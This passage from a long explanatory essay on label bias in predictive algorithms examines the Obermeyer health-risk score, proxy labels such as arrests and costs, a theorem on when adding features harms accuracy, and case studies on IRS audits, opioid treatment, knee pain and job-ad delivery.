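Optum also told reporters that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients. At the hospital in the study, doctors could enrol patients they knew to be sicker than the score indicated. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared the patients who joined the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by simulated rules.

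| Who gets a place | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients, at the actual enrolment rate for each score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions, at the actual enrolment rate for each score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

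Comparing the first two rows isolates what happened after the score was calculated. If doctors had been correcting the score for illness, the patients who enrolled should have been noticeably sicker than patients picked at random from those with similar scores, but they were not. The Black share was 0.9 percentage points higher among those who enrolled, which the researchers interpret as doctors making up for a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference, so chance could easily have produced it.

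The third row shows the effect of choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions while keeping the number from each score band unchanged. This would have raised the Black share of the programme to 26.9% and nearly doubled the amount of illness among its patients.

Doctors may not be solely to blame for this. Enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor practised, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether they had stayed continuously insured. The simulations could not include every administrative and human factor. The figures describe the whole enrolment process, and show that involving doctors in it did not make up for the score's flaws.

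### Whether chronic conditions measure need

The analysis so far measures need by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a proxy. If Black patients see doctors less often, the records may miss more of their illnesses.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates the problem using diabetes data from a national survey, which gave participants a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with the disease. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Giving the model information about race and ethnicity did not correct this.

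Missed diagnoses of this kind would mean the hospital study understated the disparity. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so doctors had fewer routine opportunities to find new conditions. If Black patients' records were less complete, the true difference in illness at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition. The label bias in cost would also be larger than $1,801, because Black patients would be sicker than White patients with the same number of recorded conditions.

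The count gives high blood pressure the same weight as cancer, and the two groups had different illnesses. High blood pressure affected 44% of Black patients and 29% of White patients, and uncomplicated diabetes affected 22% of Black patients and 8% of White patients, while cancer was slightly more common among White patients. Black patients' illnesses may therefore have been cheaper to treat on average, in which case the $1,801 difference overstates how much less care they received for the same illness. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions, the difference in cost fell to $1,144. By this estimate, about a third of the original difference came from the mix of illnesses.

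Even a list of specific conditions does not show how severe they are, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared biomarkers, physical measurements such as blood pressure and blood test results. These do not depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse blood sugar control, more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol than White patients. Systolic blood pressure differed by 5.7 mmHg, and HbA1c, the diabetes measure, differed by 0.6 percentage points. Using estimates from other studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes.

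Some of these measurements are better evidence than others. Part of the difference in HbA1c may reflect its variation by ethnicity, so the 30% may be too high. Similarly, some of the difference in creatinine, the blood measure used here for kidney disease, may not reflect a difference in disease. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that older equations estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others at the same creatinine level, and that these equations were largely accurate. Blood pressure is easier to interpret, and it also differed in the direction the researchers expected.

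A hospital also has blood results only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, so the biomarkers reduce the dependence on access to care but do not remove it. They are useful mainly because their weaknesses differ from those of the count of conditions. An error in diagnosis records would not by itself change a patient's blood pressure. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, record-keeping is unlikely to have produced the whole gap.

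The programme might also have affected the results, because patients with high scores were more likely to get extra help, which could have changed their health and costs before the researchers measured them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and found no large effect on health. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found signs of an effect on the relationship between cost and illness. It classified patients as high or low on each measure, split at the 55th percentile, and counted how often cost misclassified them on chronic conditions. The error rates differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. A likely reason is that nurses who watch patients closely also send them for more care, which raises the cost of treating the same conditions. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, so this could hardly account for the racial gap in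 the study. The effect would matter more to a developer training the next version of a score in a health system with a large programme, because patients already receiving help would look more expensive than equally sick patients who were not.

### Need and benefit

A sicker patient will not necessarily gain more from a nurse's help. Someone with six stable conditions and a good doctor may gain little, while someone with two conditions that are getting out of control may avoid a hospital stay. To choose the patients who would benefit most, a health system has to estimate what would happen to each patient with and without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems avoid this difficult problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The study tests how well the score measures need, but it does not test that assumption.

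Directing help towards people with great needs does not guarantee results. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* discusses "hotspotting", the practice of finding the patients with the greatest need and intervening in their care to reduce costs. An evaluation of one of the most prominent hotspotting programmes found that it failed, though this single failure does not show whether the programme chose the wrong patients or gave the right patients the wrong help.

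Selecting patients by high risk score also leaves out many people whom a programme might help. In *New healthcare payment models*, Crowley, Harner and colleagues (2025) ranked older adults by expected hospital use. The top 20% averaged more than 68 hospitalisations per 100 people a year, compared with 27 in the whole study population, but accounted for only half of all hospitalisations. A programme that coordinated care only for this group would not reach the patients who accounted for the other half.

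Replacing need with benefit as the target could introduce a new label bias. Coots and colleagues discuss models for deciding whom to screen for lung cancer. Some predict who will develop the disease, while another predicts how many years screening would add to a person's life. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to income, place of residence and other social conditions. A model that predicts years gained may therefore estimate a smaller benefit for Black patients, for reasons that have little to do with how well screening works.

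This limits what we can conclude from the 2019 study. The study found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, which is true regardless of who would benefit. But the claim that giving more places to sicker Black patients would improve health overall also requires that benefit rises with need, at least among patients near the threshold. The hospital also assumed this when it used the score, so it could not easily reject the study's conclusion on these grounds while continuing to select patients as before.

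### Later evidence

As an early check on different data, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) followed people in a national survey over 2015 and 2016. Average spending was about $4,000 for Black people and $5,900 for White people. In the group with the highest spending, Black people spent slightly more than White people but were considerably sicker, as measured by emergency visits, nights in hospital, priority conditions such as diabetes and stroke, and their own ratings of their health.

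The survey supports the same conclusion, and it is more independent than the manufacturer's replication because it involves neither the hospital nor the commercial score. It also shows why the raw difference in cost is a poor guide. Average spending was lower for Black people than for White people in the survey and higher at the hospital, but in both cases it was low for how sick the Black people were. One weakness of the survey is that people's ratings of their own health may mean different things in different groups.

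Most later reanalyses are less independent. Patient records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in the real ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study the effect of using fewer inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, applied a tool called AEquity to the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It used 1,024 records, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and reported that this was enough to find the least biased label. Such a tool could help a health system compare labels before training a full model. But because the data derive from the same hospital, agreement with the original study adds little to the evidence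 that cost understates need elsewhere.

Published criticism has mostly accepted the numbers and disputed how to describe the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how health data represent people, argues that the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target and its proxy, not model bias in the usual sense. This fits the three comparisons. The paper also says that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity. That is true of a test of whether cost reliably measures how much care people use. But a test of whether cost measures need in the same way for each group would have found the problem, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran essentially that test.

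It is harder to establish how widely health systems still use cost-based scores. Cost was clearly the industry's standard before the 2019 study. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Coots and colleagues still call it "a common strategy" to predict future expenses and direct care to the patients with the highest predictions, but they cite only the 2019 study for this. Their review is therefore better evidence that researchers accept the study's diagnosis than that hospitals still use these scores.

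New models that predict cost have continued to appear. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, published in January 2024, describes models that predict hospital visits, emergency visits and monthly cost for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers compared predicted with actual costs in each racial group to look for bias in the cost predictions. They also repeated the analysis without race as an input, because they were concerned that the remaining variables might underpredict risk for minorities. These checks can reveal model error, but the commercial score studied in 2019 would have done well on a comparison of predicted and actual cost.

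The financial reasons for predicting cost also remain. Crowley and colleagues report that economic pressure is leading insurers and governments to adopt fixed budgets and payments based on actuarial risk, the expected cost of covering a group of people. An organisation paid this way legitimately needs cost forecasts for its budget. The danger is that it will also use them to decide who gets a nurse, because they are already available. Actuarial methods do not require total cost as the label. Crowley and colleagues' own model, for example, predicted hospital use.

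None of this shows how many scores are now in use. *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, featured Obermeyer on how far the industry had come in the seven years since the study. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, places much of the responsibility on the leaders who buy these tools, as federal requirements narrow. He provides a checklist for examining products before purchase and sample contract clauses for getting information from vendors. He also notes that the evidence on racial bias is concentrated on Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A health system that serves many Hispanic or Asian patients would therefore have to repeat the three comparisons on its own records, because the $1,801 difference does not measure how far cost understates those patients' needs.

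## How a badly chosen label passes its bias into a model

The health-risk score predicted cost well and need poorly because a model learns the errors in its label along with everything else. If the label L is the ideal target N plus a measurement error M, the best possible prediction of the label from a set of features X is

E[L | X] = E[N | X] + E[M | X]

The last term is the part of the label's error that the features can predict. Random billing mistakes average out. But if spending falls short of need mainly for patients in certain postcodes or with few past visits, the model will learn the shortfall along with the need. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this mechanism as distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

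### Measuring the wrong thing, or measuring the right thing unevenly

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, use the term *construct gap* for a label that by definition measures something other than the ideal target. Cost is a different quantity from need, so a hospital that corrected every billing error would still have no measure of need. A construct gap causes label bias only if it is wider for one group than for another. *Label measurement bias* occurs when a label is meant to record the ideal target but is less accurate for some groups. A better instrument would solve this problem without changing the label's definition.

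When pulse oximeters misestimate blood oxygen, their errors become label measurement bias in any model that learns from their readings. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the devices missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Engineers are working on models that adjust ventilators automatically, and one trained on oximeter readings might adjust a Black patient's ventilator too late.

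Labels can also reflect the prejudices of the people who supply them, which Li and colleagues call human labelling bias. In one study they cite, people with more sexist attitudes were less likely to report gender bias in image search results. A firm that uses promotions as a label for skill may have both problems, because promotions measure something other than skill and its managers may have promoted people unfairly.

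Arrest is a flawed label for offending in two ways. Offences that nobody reports rarely lead to an arrest, and the police may respond to the same conduct differently in different places. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel cite two studies that measured conduct separately from police records. One used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering illegal drugs in Seattle. It found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

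Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the label L matches the ideal target N, so that P(L = N | G) depends on the group G. This definition doesn't account for the direction of the errors. Suppose the label wrongly marks 10% of group A as having high need and wrongly marks 10% of group B as having low need. It is correct for 90% of each group, so it is unbiased by this definition, even though it overstates the share of A in high need by 10 percentage points and understates B's by 10. The average error in each group, E[M | G], differs by 20 points. Under either definition, the recorded labels alone cannot establish label bias, because it also depends on the ideal target.

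*Ground(less) Truth* separates building a model into a measurement step and a prediction step. In the measurement step, developers decide how recorded data will stand in for the ideal target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that stand-in. Developers who train on cost have adopted cost as their measure of need, even if they never discussed it. They can check the prediction step by holding back some records and comparing the model's predictions with the labels. This does not test the measurement step, because the labels in the held-back records are also costs.

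The paper also describes the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that researchers proposed while studying a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The test is to imagine that a model predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still be wrong. If a health score perfectly predicted the cost of care, for example, sick patients who receive little care would still get low scores. The test can quickly identify a problem with the choice of label, but it cannot show how large the problem is.

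### Why more data can make matters worse

A small training set limits how much of a label's error a model can learn. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, average need was 10 points in group A and 12 in group B, but the average labels were 10 and 9. A model with too little data to tell the groups apart might give everyone the overall average of 9.5, which understates A's need by 0.5 points and B's by 2.5. With enough data, and features that distinguish the groups, the model would score A at 10, which is correct, and B at 9, which is 3 points too low. It would predict the label better, but B's disadvantage relative to A would grow from 2 points to 3.

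Li and colleagues looked for this effect in *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next. Some active learning methods try to make a model fairer by choosing cases that will help the group for which it performs worse. The researchers tested five methods and measured the results against both the recorded label and a stand-in for the ideal target.

One test used US census records from 1994, where the recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of men and a tenth of women did. To simulate an ideal target, such as a person's economic contribution, the researchers picked lower-earning women at random and changed their labels until women and men had the same proportion of positive labels. They gave a fairness-seeking algorithm 10 labelled people and let it add others one at a time, up to 200.

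The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against recorded income, and the difference shrank as the data grew. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated target, and that difference widened. Someone who saw only the recorded labels would have concluded that women were the advantaged group and that the new data was making the model fairer.

The other test used 1,471 Twitter posts, some in African American English, a dialect in which certain words are less offensive than outsiders assume. About ten paid annotators had judged whether each post was offensive. The researchers chose the annotator whose work showed the largest disparity between dialects and used that person's judgements as the recorded labels. They used earlier labels from annotators who were told to consider context as the ideal target. As the training set grew, the gap in accuracy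 between dialects closed when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the ideal target.

In both tests, the recorded labels also made the wrong group look disadvantaged. A method that collects more data on whichever group has the lower accuracy would have added data on men in the census test and on posts in other dialects in the Twitter test. Choosing the method with the smallest accuracy gap on the recorded labels would also have meant choosing the one with the largest gap on the ideal target.

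These experiments show that more data can increase unfairness, but not how often it does. The researchers built the label's error into the census simulation and deliberately chose the worst annotator for each Twitter post. The training sets were also very small. Regardless of these choices, more records with the same flawed label bring the model closer to E[L | X], so it reproduces the flaw more closely.

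### When a model should have fewer inputs

Adding features can do the same kind of harm as adding records. Developers often give a model every available input, assuming that unhelpful inputs will have no effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when the label is a proxy. Their main example is a score that predicts arrest in order to estimate offending.

In an invented example, two people were each arrested twice last year. One lives in a neighbourhood where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other lives where they make an arrest for a quarter. People like these commit an average of six offences a year in both neighbourhoods, and half of any individual's difference from that average carries over to the next year.

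| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood is likely to commit fewer offences but be arrested more often. If the model uses neighbourhood as an input, it will correctly predict those arrests and give this person the higher score. A court that reads the score as a risk of offending will then rank the two people in the wrong order. Without neighbourhood, the model would give them the same score, which is also wrong but less so.

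The reversal occurs because past arrests depend on both offending and policing. Among people with the same number of arrests, those who live under heavier policing must have offended less. Selection bias has the same structure, but here the pattern arises because the model compares people with the same arrest record, even if the data includes everyone.

### The theorem

Let X be the features already in the model and Z the feature that developers are thinking of adding. The best prediction of the label without Z is S₀ = E[L | X], and the best prediction with it is S₁ = E[L | X, Z]. The adjustment that Z makes to each person's score is R = S₁ − S₀. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a result that, in this notation, is

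E[(S₁ − N)²] − E[(S₀ − N)²] = E[R²] − 2 E[Cov(S₁, N | X)]

The left side is how much the average squared error, measured against the ideal target, changes when developers add Z. If it is positive, adding Z makes the predictions worse.

The right side comes from replacing S₁ with S₀ + R and expanding the square, which gives E[R²] + 2E[R(S₀ − N)]. Among people with the same X, the adjustments average zero and S₀ is constant, so the S₀ part of the product term is zero. The rest of the product term is −2 times the average covariance between the adjustment and N. That covariance equals the covariance between S₁ and N, because S₁ and R differ only by a constant when X is fixed.

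E[R²] is never negative, and it grows with the size of the adjustments. The covariance shows whether they go in the right direction. If the new scores tend to rise as need falls among people with the same X, the covariance is negative and both terms add to the error. If the covariance is zero, the adjustments are uncorrelated with need, and E[R²] still adds to the error.

When the label equals the ideal target, or differs from it only by independent random noise, the average covariance is exactly E[R²]. The right side is then −E[R²], so adding a feature either improves the predictions or leaves them unchanged. The usual argument for giving a model every available feature is valid under this condition, but it also assumes enough data to find the best predictions. A model trained on few records can do worse with more features even when its label is perfect.

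A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single feature Z that enters the prediction linearly, as in S₁ = f(X) + cZ. Developers should drop Z if its average covariances with the label and with the ideal target, given the other features, have opposite signs. They should also drop it if its covariance with the ideal target is zero and Z changes the predictions. In the example, neighbourhood meets the first condition because, among people with the same arrest record, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but less future offending.

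Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but they are not necessary. Suppose that, with the other features fixed, a one-unit rise in Z goes with an average rise of c in the label and d in the ideal target. The right side of the theorem then becomes c(c − 2d) multiplied by the variation in Z that the other features do not explain. If c is positive, adding Z makes the predictions worse whenever d is less than half of c, even if d is positive. For example, a feature that raises the predicted label by 10 points improves the predictions only if it goes with a rise of more than 5 points in the ideal target, measured on the same scale.

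### Arrests and costs in practice

To apply the rule, developers have to know how the feature relates to the ideal target, which they usually have no record of. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict later arrests from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data on later arrests were real, but there was no record of offending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions about how it varied with policing.

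The measure of performance was the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. Leaving out location improved performance when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including location was better when people arrested in those districts were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

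There is a reason to keep location in the model if police concentrate where crime is highest, and a reason to drop it if deployment has little to do with crime. We cannot tell from arrest records which assumption is right. Including location will usually improve predictions of arrests in either case, so better accuracy on that label is not evidence for keeping it.

The hospital data allows a firmer test because it includes a measure of illness as well as cost. Using the artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the next year's medical costs. One used 150 inputs, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then ranked patients by each model's predictions and counted how many of those selected had at least three chronic conditions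 the following year.

The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size the researchers tried, up to about 20,000 places. Both models predicted cost, so the improvement came entirely from withholding inputs.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that removing race is a weak remedy when the label is at fault. The commercial score had no race variable, but it could learn who tends to receive expensive care from detailed past costs. The smaller model had neither race nor past costs. Because the researchers removed 22 inputs together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from removing past costs and how much from removing demographics. Their measure of need and some of the information on current health both came from recorded diagnoses, which may have favoured the smaller model. If a usable measure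 of need is available, as it was here, developers can train on it directly, as the retraining experiment at the hospital did. Dropping inputs is more useful when developers lack such a measure for most people but know enough about the label's errors to judge which inputs carry them.

### Changing only the target: tax audits

If the same reasoning holds in other systems, changing only the label should change the gap between groups. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is a good test case because there are several kinds of unpaid tax and the agency has to decide which to look for.

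Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against records of self-reported race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers paid through the tax system. Among these claimants, the estimated audit rates were 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others.

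Differences in how much tax people underpaid could not fully explain why Black taxpayers were audited more often. When the researchers grouped claimants by the amount underpaid, Black taxpayers had a higher audit rate in every group.

To find the cause, the researchers used returns that the IRS had audited at random. These audits examine nearly every line and show how much tax was missing on returns the agency would not normally have checked. The researchers trained one model to predict total underpayment and another to predict only overclaimed refundable credits (credits that can result in a payment to the taxpayer). Both were the same type of model and used the same returns and features, and each selected 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit. The researchers also simulated perfect prediction by selecting returns using the true amounts.

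| Basis for choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's own selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the model's target reversed the racial gap in audit rates. When the model predicted overclaimed credits, Black taxpayers were more than twice as likely as others to be audited. When it predicted total underpayment, they were about a quarter as likely. The reversal also appears in the rows for true amounts, so it does not depend on prediction errors.

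The two targets select different taxpayers. Nobody can overclaim a credit by more than its maximum value, but there is no such limit on how much business income a person can hide. Among returns chosen for the largest total underpayment, 86% understated business income and 27% wrongly claimed a child or other dependant. Among those chosen for the largest overclaimed credits, the figures were 27% and 80%. The audits found dependant errors on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others, while the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes to the difference in dependant errors, since an unmarried person generally cannot claim a live-in partner's child even if they help to support that child.

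The table also allows a rough split between the target and the model. Moving from selection by true total underpayment to selection by predicted credits changes the gap from −0.89 to +1.75 percentage points, a rise of 2.64. If the target changes first, it accounts for 1.97 points and the prediction errors for 0.67. If the prediction errors are introduced first, the target accounts for 3.01 points and the errors for −0.37. As in the earlier example with neighbourhoods, the shares depend on the order, but the target accounts for most of the change either way.

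The 0.67 points matter because a better model could reduce them without a change in policy. Elzayn and colleagues found that errors in predicting overclaimed credits were unevenly distributed by race. They also found that birth certificates, which the IRS uses to check whether a child belongs on a return, were more likely to lack information about the father when the taxpayer was Black.

This is strong evidence about the simulated models, which differed only in their targets. The conclusion about the IRS itself is an inference, because the agency keeps its selection methods confidential and the researchers could not publish their details. Public documents describe its main program for auditing EITC claimants as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated credit model also produced a gap of 1.75 points, close to the real gap of 1.96, and real audits were much more strongly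 associated with predicted credit overclaims than with predicted total underpayment. This evidence makes it very likely that the agency's choice of target contributed to the gap.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and the total-underpayment model would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%. The researchers estimate that the additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but with the same staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. When the researchers held the share of business returns constant, the total-underpayment model selected more Black taxpayers than it did without that constraint, but still fewer than the credit model did.

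Both labels in this case measure real violations of tax law, so the gap can arise even when labels are recorded accurately. Overclaimed credits are the right target for protecting the credit programme, but the wrong one for recovering as much unpaid tax as possible. If the aim is to protect the programme, the gap under perfect prediction is a difference in base rates.

### Changing only the target: opioid treatment

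Changing the label does not always affect racial bias in the way the hospital study might suggest. In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2020) studied 42,525 Medicaid patients with opioid use disorder, 10,007 of them Black and the rest white. They imagined a clinic that could not offer medication to everyone and wanted to find the patients at greatest risk. Using the same patients and inputs, they trained models to predict who would be in the top tenth on each of four labels: total medical cost, emergency room cost, emergency psychiatric admission cost, and number of psychiatric diagnoses.

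The two psychiatric labels led the models to class a larger share of white patients as high-risk. The two broader cost labels favoured Black patients, whose total costs averaged $24,300 a year against $14,900 for white patients. A developer who had learned from the hospital study that cost disadvantages Black patients would have expected the cost labels to favour white patients.

Past treatment may partly explain this. About 24% of white patients and 9% of Black patients had received medication for their disorder, and patients who received it had lower costs and fewer emergency visits after adjustment for age, sex, race and other illnesses. Undertreatment could therefore have raised Black patients' costs, whereas in the hospital study, reduced access to care lowered them. The direction of the label bias depends on whether missing care mainly saves money or leads to expensive emergencies.

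Selection rates are incomplete evidence here too. Among patients whom the total-cost model classed as high-risk, Black patients averaged 3.4 on an index of other illnesses and white patients 2.6. This resembles the hospital result, although an average over everyone selected is a cruder comparison than one between patients with equal scores. Under the cost label, Black patients may therefore have been selected more often and still had to be sicker to qualify.

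Park and colleagues recommend choosing a label close to the problem at hand, in their case mental health and substance use. That is a sensible starting point, but psychiatric diagnoses also depend on who gets to see a psychiatrist. The study had no better measure of risk to compare the four labels with, so it shows that the choice of label changed who would get treatment, but not which label was right.

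### Knee pain: a new label and a new reader

Studies of knee osteoarthritis have repeatedly found that Black patients report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or the standard way of reading the X-ray may miss damage that causes pain. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a five-level scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. A model trained to reproduce this grade would also miss any damage that the grade misses.

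Researchers tested the second explanation by training a neural network on X-rays mainly to predict how much pain patients reported. They used 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 patients and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients in the test group reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did. The gap fell to 9.7 points when comparing knees that radiologists had graded the same, and to 6.1 points when comparing knees with the same predicted pain. The radiologists' grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's prediction for 43%.

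Patients' reports may reflect stress or other conditions outside the knee, but the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of the pain that correlated with something visible in the image. It could have learned to recognise a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis, but its predictions were still related to pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education. The network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did within each racial group.

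This comparison replaced the grade with reported pain, but it also replaced the radiologist with a neural network, which might notice more in an X-ray whichever label it was trained on. As a check on their methods, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the radiologists' grades. A network trained on grades would therefore probably have explained little more of the racial gap than the grades themselves did. This makes the label the more likely cause of the improvement, but that conclusion is inferred rather than directly tested.

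The training sample mattered too. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's predictions explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included Black patients. Predicting pain was better than relying on the grade even without Black patients in the training data, but much of the benefit depended on having both a better label and a more diverse sample.

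The choice could affect who receives a knee replacement. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified based on the radiologist's grade of the damage, and 22% based on the network's prediction. The study had no data on whether surgery would help these additional patients. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is more useful for studying differences between groups than for predicting how much pain one person has.

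### Job advertisements: an objective without a faulty label

A system can also skew its results when every number it uses is correct. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) studied a field test of an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The test ran across 190 countries, according to their 2017 presentation. The advertiser intended men and women to have the same chance of seeing the advertisement, but fewer women than men saw it.

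Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the result to price rather than to the other possible causes the presentation lists, such as the algorithm having learned to discriminate from its data or from the people who used it. Many advertisers want to reach young women, so showing them an advertisement costs more. An algorithm designed to get the most from a budget will show the advertisement to men more often, because other advertisers have outbid this one for women's attention. The published version of the study reports the same pattern on other major digital platforms.

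A small difference in price can have a large effect on who sees an advertisement. In an invented example, it costs 10 cents to show an advertisement to a man and 12 cents to show it to a woman. With $60 to spend, an algorithm that tries to reach as many people as possible will show it to 600 men and no women, provided enough men are available. Dividing the views equally between men and women would reach about 545 people, so the algorithm gains about 10% more views by excluding women.

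The prices in this account are accurate, so a better label would have no measurement error to correct. The fault is in the objective, which values views by men and women equally, so the ad system buys whichever is cheaper. An advertiser who wants equal reach has to make that part of the objective, for example by setting separate budgets for men and women, if the platform and the law allow it.

Unlike the tax simulations, Lambrecht and Tucker's study was observational. They observed how a platform delivered an advertisement and inferred the cause from what it costs to advertise to women. They did not run the same platform with a different objective, which only its owner could do. Higher prices for reaching women would produce the pattern they found, and the same pattern appears on other platforms, which makes a fault peculiar to one company less likely. But neither point shows how much of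 the gap would disappear if the algorithm stopped minimising cost.

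## How selection into the data creates, hides or reverses bias

A model trained to predict the right label can still produce unfair results if its training data leaves out some people or some people's outcomes. In some experiments, leaving people out does less harm than is often assumed. Missing outcomes can make a model favour the group that earlier decision makers discriminated against.

### Deleting people and flipping labels

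A common explanation for an unfair model is that its training data contained too few members of a disadvantaged group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by altering the training data. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, and compared groups in two ways in one of them. In some runs they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, so that women with high incomes, for example, appeared to have low ones. They tested the models on unaltered data and repeated each experiment ten times.

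The table gives the gap in false negative rates, in percentage points. A positive number means the model more often missed members of the disadvantaged group who had the positive outcome, such as a high income, a good credit record or a disease that needs attention.

| Data | Disadvantaged group | No change | Whole group deleted | A fifth of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
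|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | Women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, US census | Unmarried or divorced people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Violent crime, US communities | Communities classed as non-white | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, US census | Non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit, Germany | People aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
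| Chest X-rays | Women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs | People with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

On average, deleting the whole group widened the gap by less than one point, while flipping a fifth of its positive labels widened it by six points. Deleting 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than three points. In the income data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did as much harm as removing every woman.

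A likely reason is that a model trained only on men can still work for women if, for example, education predicts income in much the same way for both. A missing group should matter more where the relationship differs between groups. In the knee study, leaving Black patients out of the training data removed much of the network's advantage over the radiologists' grades. The chest X-rays are a special case because deleting the women's images also removed nearly half the training data.

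Flipping labels widened the gap between groups more when the other features predicted group membership well. None of the models had group membership as an input, so they could learn that a group's labels were lower only through these proxy features. In the income, crime and X-ray data, the other features predicted group membership almost perfectly, and flipping all the positive labels opened the widest gaps. In the COMPAS and employment data they predicted it poorly, so the model could not separate the group whose labels the researchers had flipped from the other group. It missed more people in both groups, and the gap changed little.

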